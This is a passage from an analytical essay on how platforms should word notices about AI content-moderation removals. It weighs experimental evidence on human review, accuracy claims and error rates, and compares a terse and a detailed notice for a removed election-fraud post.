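| Short guidelines | Enough visibility into the review | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Guidelines with examples | Enough visibility into the review | 5.15 | 5.44 |
| Bot named as reviewer | Consistent review | 5.54 | 5.55 |

The text box had by far the largest effect, though it required a little more effort. Naming the reviewer had practically no effect, even though the message about the bot justified automation as a way to help the platform handle hundreds of millions of reports a year. Telling people that a human would review their report did no better on any measure.

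The evidence for the text box is limited, though, because participants rated their ability to express themselves as soon as they had submitted the form, before anybody could have read what they wrote. As with the keyword suggestions in Molina and Sundar's experiment, the ratings would have been the same if nobody ever read the answers. The trust gained by adding a text box is justified only if the answers can change decisions.

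### Does it help to promise a human reviewer?

People generally want a person to review a decision that went against them. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a favorable result, and that a person seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people who liked to be in control of their lives preferred human review more strongly. Interaction with the reviewer mattered because it gave people a way to influence the decision and make sure the reviewer understood them.

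Some of that influence is legitimate. A user who explains that she belongs to the group a slur targets gives the reviewer a fact that changes the correct decision. The platform should consider that fact, but it has no obligation to bend the rule for a user who just hopes for a sympathetic reviewer. A text box might serve the first user even if an AI read it, provided the AI could use the information.

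Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen also conclude in a 2023 paper that whether people accept automated decisions depends on benefits and control, not on whether a human or a machine decides. According to an account on AIhub, people stop objecting to algorithms in concrete situations, where they focus on what they stand to gain. The account also raises the question of how much autonomy people would give up if told that leaving decisions to computers was easier.

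Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether human involvement makes a process seem fairer. *Fair governance with humans and machines* compared four arrangements, ranging from full human discretion to fully automated decisions. Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, and machines deciding alone as the least fair. Beliefs about accuracy partly explained the differences. Yurrita and colleagues found no benefit from human oversight, and signs that it made the process seem less consistent and more biased.

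The amount of human work may explain the disagreement. A person who checks an algorithm for mistakes has a smaller role than one who uses its prediction to make the decision, and people may give less credit for that. If so, a vague line such as "our team oversees our AI" will add little trust.

Information about the reviewer may help more. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people and a survey of 223. Only the decision-maker's profile, not the type of model or the source of its data, affected how able, benevolent and honest people thought the decision-maker was. Ratings of ability and honesty in turn affected perceived fairness. A notice should therefore describe what qualifies the reviewer, such as training on the rule or knowledge of the language. A personal name adds little, judging by "John" in the ModerHate experiment,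 and it exposes a contractor to angry users.

None of this shows that human review improves the decisions. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) summarizes a 2022 study in which a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. A platform that wanted only acceptance would therefore add human review even if it reduced accuracy.

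### When is "reviewed by a person" true?

Suppose a contractor sees an appeal for four seconds, with the AI's verdict already on the screen, and presses "confirm". The platform can truthfully say that a person reviewed the appeal, but the user will imagine a much more careful review.

Mahlow (2026), in *Factors That Matter*, reviewed research on combining people and machines in content moderation and identified 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. He notes that definitions of a "human in the loop" vary widely between academic disciplines, and that people help design and train the systems as well as make decisions. With so many factors involved, a person's presence alone doesn't show that a review was meaningful. The varying definitions also give platforms room to count almost anything as human involvement.

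In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticizes the assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. If they can't, requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe.

For a notice, the claim is true in substance if the reviewer read this post and the user's explanation, understood the language and the rule, had enough time, and could overturn the AI without a penalty. A platform can check the result as well as the conditions. Imagine that it takes 1,000 appeals, has a separate group of specialists examine them carefully, and learns that 300 of the removals were wrong. If the ordinary reviewers had reversed only 20 of the 1,000, they missed at least 280 of the 300 mistakes:

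280 ÷ 300 = 93%

Those reviewers are confirming the AI's decisions, whatever the notice calls their work. Reviewers of a very accurate system should rarely overturn it, so agreement with the AI is not suspicious in itself. The specialists' count makes the comparison possible.

Griffin and Stallman argue on Verfassungsblog that human review of every contested decision is "neither practical nor desirable". They doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post. They think human involvement is worthwhile when it corrects errors and bias, or gives users a justification they can understand.

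That is a good argument against giving everyone a right to a brief human review, but a weaker one against careful review of appeals under a few disputed rules. If a platform removed 200,000 posts a month under one disputed rule and users appealed 5% of them, reviewers who spent five minutes on each appeal would need about 830 hours a month, or roughly five full-time jobs. Giving the same attention to every spam appeal would take far more time and resolve few real disputes.

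### Raising trust and improving judgment

Most experiments on notices ask whether people's ratings rise. A user is better off only if the notice helps her accept correct removals and contest wrong ones. Imagine a platform where 88 of every 100 removals are correct, with these made-up reactions:

| Notice | Accept a correct removal | Accept a wrong removal | Average acceptance | Gap between correct and wrong |
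|---|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 60% | 50% | 59% | 10 points |
| "Our AI is 99% accurate" | 75% | 70% | 74% | 5 points |
| Specific reason | 65% | 35% | 61% | 30 points |

A platform that tested these notices for trust would choose the one that claims accuracy. Acceptance would rise by 15 points, but users would become worse at noticing the platform's mistakes. To find out which notice helps people judge removals, researchers have to show them both correct and incorrect ones. The ModerHate experiment showed only obvious violations, so it could not test whether an explanation informed people or only reassured them.

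Accuracy figures are a particularly tempting way to gain trust because they can work even when they are made up. An invented 97% accuracy figure weakened the influence of people's prior beliefs about gun statistics.

Even a true accuracy figure can mislead, because a system can handle more than 99% of posts correctly while many of its removals are wrong. A user whose post was removed needs the error rate for removals under the rule she supposedly broke.

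Platforms shouldn't estimate a rule's error rate from successful appeals. Suppose a platform removed 10,000 posts under one rule, 1,200 of them by mistake. If users appealed 500 of the removals and won 200 times, the platform could report that it reversed 2% of its removals. That figure would miss the other 1,000 mistakes, because nobody appealed them or the appeal failed. An accurate estimate requires checking a random sample of removals under that rule. If reviewers checked 400 and found 48 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 12%, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

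The error rate should also be specific to the user's language. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in the training data for languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Users can't infer the error rate in either language from a 12% rate in English.

### Two notices for one removal

On the night of an American election, a user might post, "Ward 6 was still 'finding' mail ballots at midnight. We all know what that means." The platform has a rule against claims of fraud that the state election authority has rejected. Critics object that the rule lets officials judge complaints about their own work, and supporters reply that false claims of fraud spread faster than anyone can refute them. People could also disagree about whether the post breaks the rule, since it only hints at fraud.

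The first notice is short:

> Removed by our AI system.

A user who is told only that AI removed her post learns nothing that would help her evaluate the decision. She may accept the removal because she thinks machines are impartial, or reject it because she thinks they miss context. Neither reaction depends on what she wrote or on the rule.

The second notice is longer:

> An AI system found and removed your post, which ended "We all know what that means." From election day until officials certify the result, we remove claims of fraud that the state election authority has rejected, and the system took that sentence as one. No person has read your post. Last month our reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen removals under this rule and judged 48 of them (12%) to be mistakes. If you think your post doesn't break the rule, you can tell us what you meant. A reviewer trained on this rule will read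 your explanation within three days and can restore the post. Our election policy team, led by Maria Lind, wrote the rule, and you can read the team's reasons and the main criticisms of the rule here. If you think the rule is wrong, you can tell us why. This won't restore your post, but every three months the team answers the most common objections in public.

A version for EU users would need a few more lines, for example on how long the removal lasts and how to go to a dispute body or a court.

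Some of these lines have experimental support, and others rest on a view about what platforms owe people.

| Line in the second notice | Main basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence at issue and the rule | Evidence | Specific reasons raised perceived transparency in the ModerHate experiment, and explanations made people feel better informed in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues |
| Who wrote the rule, with reasons and criticisms | Principle | People should be able to hold someone responsible for a value choice; the moderation experiments haven't tested this line |
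| What the AI did, and that no person has read the post | Principle | Users have a claim to the truth, even if it lowers trust in an ambiguous case |
| Error rate for this rule | Principle | It helps users decide whether to appeal; experiments show that accuracy figures change trust, but not that people use them well |
| Space to explain | Evidence | A text box gave people a stronger sense of voice in the experiment by Shim and Jhaver |
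| Trained human reviewer | Both | People prefer human review, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak |
| Separate objection to the rule | Principle | Correct enforcement can't answer a complaint about the rule |

The last row needs the most justification because few platforms offer anything like it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper on automated decisions, warns that asking whether a person intervened properly can hide the larger problem that the decision itself is unethical. A standard appeal has the same limitation. If the reviewer finds that the post did hint at fraud, the appeal fails without addressing the user's objection to letting officials decide what counts as fraud. The error rate doesn't address her objection either, because the reviewers who found 48 mistakes were applying the rule as written.

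The Oversight Board already partly separates these questions by publishing policy advisory opinions as well as decisions on individual cases. The second notice would give ordinary users a small version of that separation. It would serve them badly if nobody acted on their objections, because the platform would gain goodwill for listening without changing anything. The promise to answer in public is meant to make that harder, and a platform unwilling to keep that promise should leave it out of the notice.

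Publishing the 12% figure could also force the platform to defend its threshold. Under the Santa Clara Principles, which EFF quotes, companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. Users could reasonably ask whether one mistake in eight meets that standard for political speech in an election week. That is a good reason to disclose the figure, though some platforms will see it as a reason to keep it private.

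### Length, gaming and unread notices

The second notice is about 160 words long, and the first is five. More information isn't always better. Yurrita's participants described a tension between the amount of information and making it understandable to everyone, and in the flagging experiment, guidelines with examples brought no statistically significant gain over short guidelines. A platform could put the reason and the appeal first and let users open the rest. The visible part should include what AI did, because a disclosure that most people never open informs few of them. For routine spam, a sentence or two is enough.

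A more serious worry is that people will use the details to evade the rules. A spammer who learns which phrase triggered a removal can reword the message in seconds. The second notice therefore leaves out the system's score, the threshold and the other signals it uses. It does identify the offending sentence, so a determined user could post a vaguer hint next time. A rule on political speech is partly meant to cause that change, since a user who drops the allegation has complied. Platforms have a stronger case for secrecy against organized campaigns that test many versions of a message. They could send those accounts shorter notices, but they should still give everyone else a specific one.

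Many users won't read the notice and may see only that their post is gone. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, about 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but they were paid survey participants, and the analysis excluded those who failed an attention check. Better notices will therefore change average trust less than experiments suggest.

Notices can still be worth writing for the minority who read them, which probably includes those who feel most wronged. A journalist or a dispute body can also use a notice that the user only skimmed. If thousands of people have notices that give the error rate for the same rule, the platform will find it awkward to quote only its overall accuracy.

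People who report posts also want to hear back. When Shim and Jhaver asked participants how to improve the reporting form, the most common suggestion was to tell people the outcome and review reports promptly, at 29% of the coded suggestions. Someone who reported the Ward 6 post and learned that the platform had left it up would have the same questions about the rule, the AI and the chance of a mistake.
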